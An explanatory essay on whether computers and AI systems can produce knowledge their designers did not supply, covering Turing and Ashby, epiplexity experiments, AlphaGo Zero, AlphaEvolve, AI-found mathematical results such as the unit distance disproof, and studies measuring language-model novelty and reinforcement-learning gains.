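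Results can supply part of the selection. A win or a loss supplies at most one bit, so singling out one arbitrary text takes at least 475 wins and losses. A result supplies less when one outcome was likely, and if a program wins nine games in ten, each game yields about 0.47 bits on average. Turing noted this limit in 1950, writing that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, and who would end up very sore. He therefore wanted to give the machine orders through a separate channel, in some symbolic language.

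A selection can also come from a test that somebody writes down. Turing gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program that tries each number in turn from 51 reaches 81 on the thirty-first attempt. Nobody put 81 into the program in the ordinary sense, but somebody did in the sense of the complexity bound, because the test and the counting loop together completely describe it.

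The bound is a poor way to settle the argument because it takes no account of work. A test for 100-character texts can also be short, such as one that accepts only a correct proof of some theorem in a compact notation. The first text that passes would then have low complexity, and by this measure whoever wrote the test put the proof in. But finding it might take up to 10<sup>143</sup> attempts. It would be odd to say that someone who supplied everything except those attempts had supplied the proof.

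### Ashby's chess player and Bigelow's objection

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a leading figure in cybernetics, argued in 1952 that a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. The machine would vary its play at random and keep whatever led to better results. According to the introduction to a set of his papers reprinted as *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby concluded that the true designer of such a machine is its builder together with the environment that sends it information. Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with Wiener, objected that randomness adds no information.

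In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), one of the reprinted papers, Ashby answered a similar critic, who says that a device can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than he can. Ashby compared this critic to a medieval engineer who argues that no machine can amplify a man's strength, because no machine gives out more work than goes in. Yet a stoker shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running without breaking any law of physics, because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal. Ashby thought that designers could amplify selection in the same way, by selecting the thing that does the main selecting.

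His example is a man who needs a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green. The man chooses Green, and this one-bit selection leads to a selection of 15.6 bits when his secretary finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory.

The arithmetic is right, but the secretary can find the number, and so supply the other bits, only because somebody else compiled the directory. Ashby measured how many alternatives each person chose from, but the critic was asking where the knowledge needed for choosing came from. Similarly, the stoker gets more power than he puts in because the energy was already in the coal.

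By this reasoning, Bigelow was right about randomness in the chess player, but wrong if he meant that his point settled the case against the machine. A coin toss carries no information about which chess moves are good. (A long series of tosses does add algorithmic complexity, because it has no short description, but that kind of information doesn't help win games.) Nor is randomness necessary. Suppose the machine has 1,024 possible ways to weigh up a position. It could draw them at random, or it could start with number 1 and work through the list, as Turing's program did with the numbers from 51. Either way, it can generate the candidates without knowing which are good, then choose among them by the results of its games. Since 1,024 is 2<sup>10</sup>, it needs at least ten wins or losses to single out the best setting, and in practice many more, because a good setting sometimes loses.

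The results can carry information that the designer never had. This information comes from the machine's opponents if it plays strong ones, and from the rules of chess if it plays only against itself. The designer supplied those rules but didn't know their consequences. Ashby's conclusion therefore still holds, and selection explains why. Samuel's checkers program, which got its weights from play and learned to beat him, is a small example.

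Ashby had also built a machine that worked this way, the homeostat. It consisted of four connected boxes, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle in the middle, the machine kept changing its own internal settings until they did. It drew the settings from about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. He did not know in advance which of them would work, so the homeostat is evidence against the foresight reading. It is not evidence against the framework reading, because he had decided what counted as working.

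Ashby considered time the more serious difficulty, and he spent about half of the 1956 paper on it. If a problem has 1,000 parts with 100 options each, there are 100<sup>1,000</sup> combinations, and no machine could test them all. But if a machine can test each part separately, it needs only 100,000 tests. At one test a second, that takes a little over a day.

The saving is just as dramatic with the 100-character texts, where 2,700 attempts are enough if an evaluator identifies which characters are right. However, an evaluator that can do this for an arbitrary text must already contain the text, so the machine would be indirectly copying what its designer had put in. What search results prove about the content reading therefore depends on how the evaluator works. An evaluator that plays out a game or runs an experiment, rather than comparing candidates with a stored answer, can reject bad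 candidates without anybody having known the good ones.

### What an observer with limited time can learn

The complexity bound does not account for computation because it assumes an observer with unlimited time. Such an observer could work out all the good play in chess from the rules alone. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and defines epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

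The definition starts from the idea that one can describe data in two parts, a program that makes predictions about the data and then whatever the program fails to predict. Consider every program that runs within some time limit *T*, and choose the program *P* that makes the total

length of *P* + expected bits still needed to specify the data, given *P*'s predictions

as small as possible. The epiplexity of the data is the length of this best program. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that looks random to this observer.

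As a made-up example, take data a million bits long. If the data are coin tosses, the best program is a very short one that predicts nothing, so epiplexity is close to zero and entropy is about a million bits. If the data are alternating 0s and 1s, both are close to zero. If the data are English prose, a program of 100,000 bits that captures spelling and grammar might leave only 300,000 bits unexplained. The total of 400,000 bits is far less than a million, so the longer program is better, and the epiplexity is its length, 100,000 bits.

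A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small random number, the seed, into a long string that looks random. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and discover that the string contains very little information. Assuming that secure generators exist, as cryptographers generally believe, Finzi and colleagues prove that to an observer with a realistic time limit the string is almost pure entropy, with almost no structure. For such an observer, a deterministic program can therefore output more information than it was given, which the older theory rules out.

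The researchers looked for cases where computation creates structure as well as randomness. They used rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At each step, a cell's new state depends on its present state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule, and 256 rules are possible. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict a row's state 48 steps later. They then estimated epiplexity and entropy for 100 million tokens of output from each of three rules.

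| Rule | What happened in training | Entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The models soon predicted as well as possible | Low | Low |
| 30 | The models made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The models kept improving slowly as computing power increased | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy because it sets each cell to the opposite of its left-hand neighbour. After 48 steps the flips have cancelled out and the pattern has moved 48 places to the right. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel and collide, which a model can learn to recognise. The programs behind the three sets of data differ by at most eight bits, so the complexity bound is practically the same for all of them, even though what the models could learn from each set was very different.

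Another experiment bears more directly on the content reading. The researchers took rows of 32 cells, applied rule 30 four times, and trained models to predict the result with the first *h* cells of the original row hidden, where *h* ranged from zero to five. There are 2<sup>*h*</sup> ways to fill in the hidden cells, and the best possible prediction leaves *h* bits of uncertainty. The models reached this limit every time, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with *h*, as one would expect if they tried every way of filling in the hidden cells (32 ways when *h* is five) and discarded those that did not fit the part of the answer they had already seen.

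The program that made the data did not reason by elimination. It applied a rule and deleted some cells, without having to work out what a missing cell had been. If the models do reason by elimination, they learned a procedure that was not in the program behind their data. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from patterns in the models' errors and other measures of their performance, not from examining their internals. The case is still a good counterexample to the content reading in its ordinary sense. The foresight reading holds up here, though, because the researchers designed the task so that a model would need such a procedure.

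What a model learns can also depend on the order in which the same facts are presented. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games written as a list of moves followed by the final position, and others on the same games with the final position first. Working out the position from the moves is much easier than working out the moves from the position, and the harder, position-first order produced higher epiplexity. After some further training, the two kinds of model did equally well on chess puzzles, but those trained with the position first were clearly better at judging who was ahead, even though both had received the same information about the games.

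Epiplexity is a limited measure of originality because it measures how much structure a model takes in, but not whether that structure is useful or already known to people. The estimates also depend on the type of network and how well the researchers trained it. And the amount of structure can fall when the observer gets more powerful. In another experiment with rule 54, some models had to predict the final row directly, while others could write out intermediate rows. With modest computing power, the direct models did better and kept learning more about the travelling patterns. With enough computing power, the step-by-step models suddenly overtook them, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the step-by-step models had probably just learned the rule and applied it repeatedly.

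One could take this as support for Samuel, since the model used the rich structure only when it lacked the computing power to follow the rule directly. With enough power, it needed nothing beyond what the programmer had written. But following the rule directly is seldom possible. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone and came to play far better than any person. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes, while the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. A short program that followed every line of play to the end would play perfectly without those parameters, but no computer could finish the calculation. Samuel could still have said that all of AlphaZero's chess was in the rules from the start, but nobody could have extracted it without a great deal of computing.

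## What have machines found that nobody knew before?

AlphaZero's chess grew out of an earlier project on Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Until the 2010s even the best Go programs lost to professionals. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever played at that stage. A commentator at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and professionals came to admire the move.

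DeepMind trained a network in AlphaGo to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, then improved the network by having it play against versions of itself. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose move 37 about once in 10,000 times. It played the move anyway because its search, which tried out continuations and estimated who would win, rated it highly. The move was therefore not imitation, but it is weak evidence of new knowledge because nobody can prove that it was the best move on the board.

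### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned Go without any human games. Like the made-up draughts program, it started with random weights and played against itself, but its network also estimated who would win from each position. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulated continuations, with more of them spent on moves that the network favoured or that had turned out well so far. After the game, the training procedure shifted the weights so that the network's probability for each move came closer to the share of simulations that move had received, and its estimate of who would win came closer to the actual result.

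In a made-up example, the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the continuations go so well that 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations end up on it, so the new target for that move is 75%. The next search starts from a better guess, so it can look further along the good lines and produce better targets again. The results of the games keep the process from going wrong, because they come from the rules and not from the network's own estimates. After three days and about 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

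People gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, the objective of winning, the network design and the search procedure. It rediscovered corner sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, and later came to choose previously unknown variations over them. The rediscoveries also count against the content reading, because nobody had put those sequences into the program.

A program may be stronger because it calculates more, without containing any idea that a person could learn. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap: Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut et al., 2025) looked for such ideas in chess. AlphaZero's network converts each position into a long list of numbers as it processes it. The researchers took cases where the search had chosen one line of play over another, and looked for a pattern in those numbers that was consistently stronger along the chosen line.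 They kept a pattern only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and if positions illustrating it could be used to teach a weaker network to choose AlphaZero's moves in similar positions.

Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. All four did better on the new puzzles. Four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the kinds of moves AlphaZero plays. Still, the result is hard to explain if the players learned nothing from the program.

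### Proposing code and scoring it

In May 2025 DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better computer programs. A person writes a rough first program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs a program and scores the result. AlphaEvolve puts some of the better programs found so far into a prompt with their scores, and a language model proposes changes to the code. The evaluator scores the changed program, and if it does well, AlphaEvolve saves it for possible use in later prompts.

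Each call to the model still only predicts text. But Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that a system can do things a single prediction can't if it feeds results back into the next prompt.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The school method for two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Using it twice on 4×4 matrices, once on their 2×2 blocks and once inside the blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve reduced this to 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The saving compounds when people apply the method to the blocks of a large matrix. Other researchers soon found a version with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers.

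People had chosen this problem and written a numerical search program as a starting point. AlphaEvolve improved that program, which then found the method. Anyone can check the method by multiplying out the formulas.

### The unit distance conjecture

It can be hard to establish that a solution to an open problem in pure mathematics is new. In October 2025 a manager at OpenAI announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found solutions that were already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, had marked them as open because he didn't know of any solutions.

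Seven months later OpenAI had a real discovery to announce. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, one unit apart, give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A grid does better if we use a longer distance. Since 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², each point well inside a large grid has twelve others exactly 5 steps away. Shrink the grid fivefold and these distances become 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs. By choosing distances with more and more such representations, Erdős reached

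*n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup>

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The exponent sinks back towards 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and most experts agreed.

OpenAI (2026) reported on 20 May that an unreleased model had proved them wrong. For infinitely many values of *n*, there are arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. The discovery is about how the number of pairs grows, and nobody could show it in a drawing, because the extra factor *n*<sup>0.014</sup> doesn't reach 2 until *n* is about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

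The proof treats grid points as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. In this system the prime 5 splits into two factors, (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), which gives 25 its extra representations. Erdős in effect used more and more primes within this one system. The model kept the primes fixed and used an endless sequence of richer systems, called number fields, in which each prime splits into more and more factors. Number theorists already knew how to construct such a sequence.

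The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one richer system and use it throughout. Sawin explains in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that this gives the same bound as the grid, whichever system one picks. A mathematician who tried it would have had no reason to think that the choice mattered. Jacob Tsimerman, another contributor, had looked for a counterexample himself. He had thought of using systems of increasing complexity, but found them "very scary" to work with.

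OpenAI's staff chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős's problems for testing a general-purpose model. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the proof in one go, and people then used an OpenAI coding tool to improve the presentation. Arul Shankar, who read a record of the model's reasoning, found that it had spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture. The model's conclusion that the conjecture is false was the unpopular answer.

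Outside mathematicians checked the proof and simplified it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) also describes a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean version is 14,831 lines long and assumes two older theorems.

### How much of it was new?

All the main ingredients were already in the literature. Bloom thought people had missed the result because a mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect number fields to help and know the relevant theory. Melanie Matchett Wood argued that a team with the nine contributors' expertise would have found the counterexample if it had spent about as much time on the problem as the contributors spent on the model's solution. But she added that nobody would have had a reason to assemble such a team.

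The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a way to measure what was missing. Suppose that an expert receives hints, written as compactly as possible, until they can reconstruct the proof. The difficulty of the proof is then roughly

2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*

where *k* is the length of the hints in bits and *t* is the time the expert still needs. The first term is there because an expert without hints could try all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible sequences of them. "Look for a counterexample" would be a one-bit hint if a proof and a counterexample seemed equally likely. It is worth more to someone who firmly believes the conjecture. An expert who gives it one chance in sixteen of being false gains four bits.

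Gowers guessed, admitting that he was speculating wildly, that the hints for this proof would be fairly short. He thought an earlier human proof about a related problem would have needed many more hints. He was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, since a proof of the conjecture would probably have required a major new idea. But he didn't expect the relief to last, and bet that AI would soon solve problems that are harder to explain away. Shankar was less reserved and credited current models with "original ingenious ideas".

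The computer scientist Cal Newport was more sceptical. In an email that Marcus published in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, he compared the model to the software that let architects design more daring buildings. This comparison gives the model too little credit, because an architect decides what to draw, while nobody had told the model to look for a counterexample or to try number fields.

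A few months later a similar question came up about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model. OpenAI had announced ten further results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Scientific American reported that one of Astra's key steps combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Combining two published ideas does not show much independence from human work, but mathematicians also publish papers that do this.

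### Counting the failures

Wood also warned that a single success doesn't show how often models claim proofs that turn out to be wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, set up a test that counts failures as well as successes. Bloom picked 68 conjectures by Erdős that were open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and interesting. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and an offline library of mathematics papers. The model must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, and a separate program checks it.

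Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first results on 1 September. Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts but solved two others in only one attempt in three. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, most of it spent on failures, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved.

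Having to use Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. The model's proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but a Lean version that also proved the older theorems behind it ran to 1.2 million lines. Astra might therefore have found arguments that it could not write out in Lean within the budget.

By 29 October people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

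### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that the company had given its system about 4,000 problems, so it claimed success on roughly one in eleven. The company did not say which problems the model had failed to solve. An average result took as much computing as three hours of using ChatGPT's most expensive version.

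OpenAI said that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, the prompt told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it".

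The checking is far from complete. At publication, 127 of the solved problems came with code that a computer could check. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), though the two figures may not count the same things. A Lean proof shows only that the formal statement follows, so a person still has to check that this statement means what the manuscript claims.

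OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It revised fourteen more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

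Correct results may also be of little interest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had been checked with the proof assistant Lean. Even if only the machine-checked results hold up, the model still solved well over a hundred problems whose answers its makers could not have looked up.

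In late October, OpenAI claimed three more results, including a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption in computer science about how slow some calculations must be. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reports that the proof-checking program Lean has confirmed them.

### Whose idea was it?

The most famous of these results is also the hardest to assign credit for. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and since 2000 a $1 million prize has been offered for settling whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down. The Next Web reported that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours.

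Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems. They alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described the dispute as one about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that Buckmaster later raised the possibility that mathematicians who use such models had unknowingly given them information that helped the models finish first.

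The published reports don't settle this, and the proof may not either. Mathematicians could recognise a borrowed idea in it, but two groups can reach the same idea independently, especially when many people are close to a solution. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) had expected this to be the next prize problem to be solved. They believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had so far learned very little from it.

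The answer matters more for the content reading than for the foresight reading. If the key ideas came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, people put them in, even if OpenAI's engineers didn't know they were there. But the engineers still could not have foreseen the proof.

### What the discoveries do to the two readings

The foresight reading is wrong about particular results. OpenAI's engineers could reasonably expect a strong model to solve some of 4,000 problems, but they had to run it to learn which ones. Anyone who predicted the answer to the unit distance problem from expert opinion would have been wrong. Designers can still foresee the form of a result. They could know in advance that AlphaEvolve would return a program with a score, and that a model working in Lean would return a proof, a disproof or nothing.

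The content reading fails most clearly for AlphaGo Zero, because it had no human games to draw on. It holds for the ingredients of the unit distance proof but not for the construction, which nobody had published and most experts did not think possible. Epoch AI's paper *FrontierMath Erdős* grants that recombining known results can be legitimate research, and that it is often hard to judge how far a solution goes beyond them. Mathematicians have judged these particular results new by comparing them with the literature they know. How much language models add to their training text in general is a separate question.

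People also chose nearly all the problems and decided what would count as solving them. DeepMind chose Go and matrix multiplication, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures, and the rules of a game or of logic determined whether an answer was right. The October manuscripts may include exceptions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

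## Do language models add anything to what people have written?

A language model learns from text that people wrote, so the content reading becomes the claim that the model can only recombine that text. Mathematicians compared the unit distance proof with the literature, but nobody can do this for millions of everyday answers, so researchers have looked for automatic measures of novelty.

### Comparing answers with the training text

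In the simplest test of novelty, researchers cut a model's output into runs of, say, five consecutive words and count how many occur nowhere in the training text. This detects copying, which does happen, but misses paraphrase. "The committee rejected the plan because it cost too much" and "Members turned the proposal down on grounds of expense" don't share even two words in a row, so the second sentence would count as completely new. Longer runs are even less informative, because most runs of twenty words are new whoever writes them. Lin points out that worrying about copied wording can also distract from a more common failure, in which a model borrows an argument or a method without its words.

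Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared meanings instead. They used a separate network to turn each passage into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for passages of similar meaning. The novelty of an output *y* is then its distance from the closest passage *d* in the training text:

novelty of *y* = the smallest value of 1 − cos(*y*, *d*) over all passages *d*

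The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

Human writing also resembles earlier writing, so the researchers divided each similarity score by the typical score of human text that the models had not seen. If human passages typically score 0.5 and a model's passage scores 0.6, the result is 1.2, meaning the model's passage resembles the training text more than human writing typically does.

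The tests used SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. When the models continued Reddit posts and scientific papers, SmolLM scored about 1, roughly the same as the human text, and SmolLM2 scored slightly higher. Both stayed closer to their training text when they were given no text to continue.

Gibberish resembles nothing in the training text, so it counts as very novel. To account for this, the researchers also scored three sets of tasks using only answers that had passed a quality check. Solutions to school maths problems stayed close to the training text, presumably because there are a limited number of ways to set out a sum. Answers to general questions resembled it less. Models that developers had tuned to follow instructions scored as more novel than the untuned versions. Davydov and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning teaches a model to compose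 its answers differently. But they searched only the text from the first stage of training, so an answer borrowed from the tuning examples would also count as new.

One of the researchers' examples shows how hard it is to separate novelty from error. The question was what happens if you swallow gum, and the reference answer was that it passes through the digestive system. The untuned model's answer, that swallowing gum is not harmful, scored 4.88, very close to the training text. The tuned model's answer, which included a warning about a blockage, scored 0.51. The researchers counted both answers as correct, but the more novel one looks worse.

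Measuring similarity of meaning can also miss a discovery, because a sentence saying the unit distance conjecture is false would probably score as very close to the many sentences saying it is true. The models were also tiny, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The larger SmolLM2 models kept closer to their training text than the smaller ones, so it is risky to assume that much bigger models also score like people.

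### Does the training text set a limit?

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that language models can only interpolate because of how they work. They say a task lies beyond a model's "novelty horizon" if it needs an output outside the convex hull of the training data (the set of all weighted averages of the training examples), causal reasoning that the model did not pick up from the data, or information from after the data ends.

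However, a system that only recombines its examples can still produce something outside their convex hull, which is the set of their weighted averages. Suppose a model has learned from three examples with two features each, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their weighted averages fill a triangle. The point (1, 1) combines the first feature of (1, 0) with the second feature of (0, 1), and it lies outside that triangle.

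Kimuya and colleagues tested their claim on an electrical circuit in which diodes limit the voltage during a short circuit. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write a program that would generate ten minutes of simulated measurements, once giving it only the basic voltages and currents and once giving it the full experimental procedure. They compared the results with real measurements from their earlier work.

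In the real data, the resistance typically differed from voltage divided by current by about 0.006 ohms. In the generated data, it differed by about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> ohms, which is computer rounding error. Kimuya and colleagues conclude that the model treated Ohm's law as algebra, when it should have treated voltage and current as two separate noisy measurements. But they had asked for computed resistance, and the obvious way to compute it is to divide voltage by current.

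Other failures are harder to excuse. With the full procedure, the model produced only voltages below 0.3 volts, too low for the diodes to matter. The data also had far too many extreme values, with a kurtosis of 65.4, compared with about 0 for ordinary bell-shaped noise. When the researchers asked for the numbers directly, without a program, the kurtosis sometimes exceeded 200.

The study tested one model on one circuit, and the paper dates the version of GPT-5.2 to March 2024, before that model existed. The comparison is also a problem, because a physicist who had never used this circuit would have to run the experiment to know its sensor noise too. The physicist might well simulate the diodes better than GPT-5.2 did, but that would show more skill, not more originality. So the study is decent evidence that people should not let a model make up their measurements, but weak evidence that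 a model cannot have a new idea.

### Models that know less

In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) made models ignorant of one subject at a time and then asked them to solve problems in that subject. If a model's ideas come from its training text, one might expect it to have fewer of them after losing part of that text, but they found nearly the opposite.

The researchers trained small models of about 1 billion parameters from scratch on text that excluded the subject. Training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch would have cost too much, so they took one already trained on unfiltered text and kept training it on filtered text until it did badly on the subject. As controls, they used an ordinary model of the same size, with and without an instruction to pretend it had never heard of the subject. Each model produced 32 ideas for each of three prompts.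 A much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then developed every idea into a proposal, and GPT-5.6 Luna rated the ideas and proposals from 1 to 10 for novelty, utility and feasibility.

| Subject | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dental hygiene | Ignorant model more novel | Ignorant model more novel |
| Neuroevolution (evolving neural networks) | No clear difference | Ignorant model more novel |
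| Vaccination | Not tested | Ignorant model more novel |
| Backpropagation (the standard way to train neural networks) | Not tested | No clear difference |

When asked for a way to clean teeth, the ordinary small model tended to suggest products such as a toothbrush with Bluetooth. The ignorant model suggested a "tongue stone", which the user pushes around the mouth with the tongue. The ignorant model's ideas were less feasible at first, but the gap disappeared after Gemini worked on them. Telling the ordinary model to pretend to be ignorant did not help much. It sometimes ignored the instruction or explained what a toothbrush is.

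The model that lacked knowledge of dental care could hardly have copied the tongue stone from writing on that subject. It presumably combined material from other subjects, so this is still recombination. But the familiar answer no longer crowded out the others, and that seems to have been enough for the model to produce a different one. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, is a much stronger example of the same effect.

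The ratings are the weak point, because they came from another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A high score means that this model rated an idea as unusual, and nobody has built a tongue stone to test whether it cleans teeth. The advantage also disappeared when the subject was too hard for the model, so a lack of knowledge helps only a model that is otherwise competent.

### What reinforcement learning adds

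In the draughts example, reinforcement learning produced a strategy that no person had supplied. Developers now also use it on base models, language models trained only to predict text, by rewarding them for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

The usual test is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. In the made-up example below, training raises the chance of solving problem A from 2% to 60% but lowers the chance for problem B from 1% to zero.

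| | Base model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1 attempt | Base model, 100 attempts | Trained model, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 2% | 60% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| Average | 1.5% | 30% | 75% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning do far better than their base models with one attempt at a problem, but worse with a hundred. The pattern held in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised success on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered success within 256 attempts.

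A model can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition used in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing finds the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school maths questions, and for five of six in the AIME, leaving out one unclear case. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

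They conclude that this kind of training makes existing solutions more likely but does not add new ones. By contrast, a small model that learned from a stronger model's worked solutions did better regardless of the number of attempts. So a model could gain new methods, but it got them from the stronger model.

The limit arises because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the procedure samples eight attempts, there is less than a 1% chance that any of them succeeds, and without a success there is nothing to strengthen. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this and argues that developers can get past the limit by adding outside structure to the training, so that the model begins to solve problems it could not solve before.

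*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes another way past it, which is to train the model on parts of a problem that it can already solve. Suppose that a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right one time in ten. It will get all ten right only once in ten billion attempts, but it succeeds at single steps often enough to learn from them. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem about 35% of the time. No individual step is new, but the model can now solve a problem that the base model would not have solved in any realistic number of attempts.

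Experiments in *Select and Improve* (2026) support parts of both positions. Researchers first taught models to reason forwards from the start of a problem, backwards from the end, or either way at random. Through reinforcement learning, the models that knew both methods then learned to pick the right one for each type of problem. Models that knew only one method never learned the other, though they learned to use theirs on longer problems than before.

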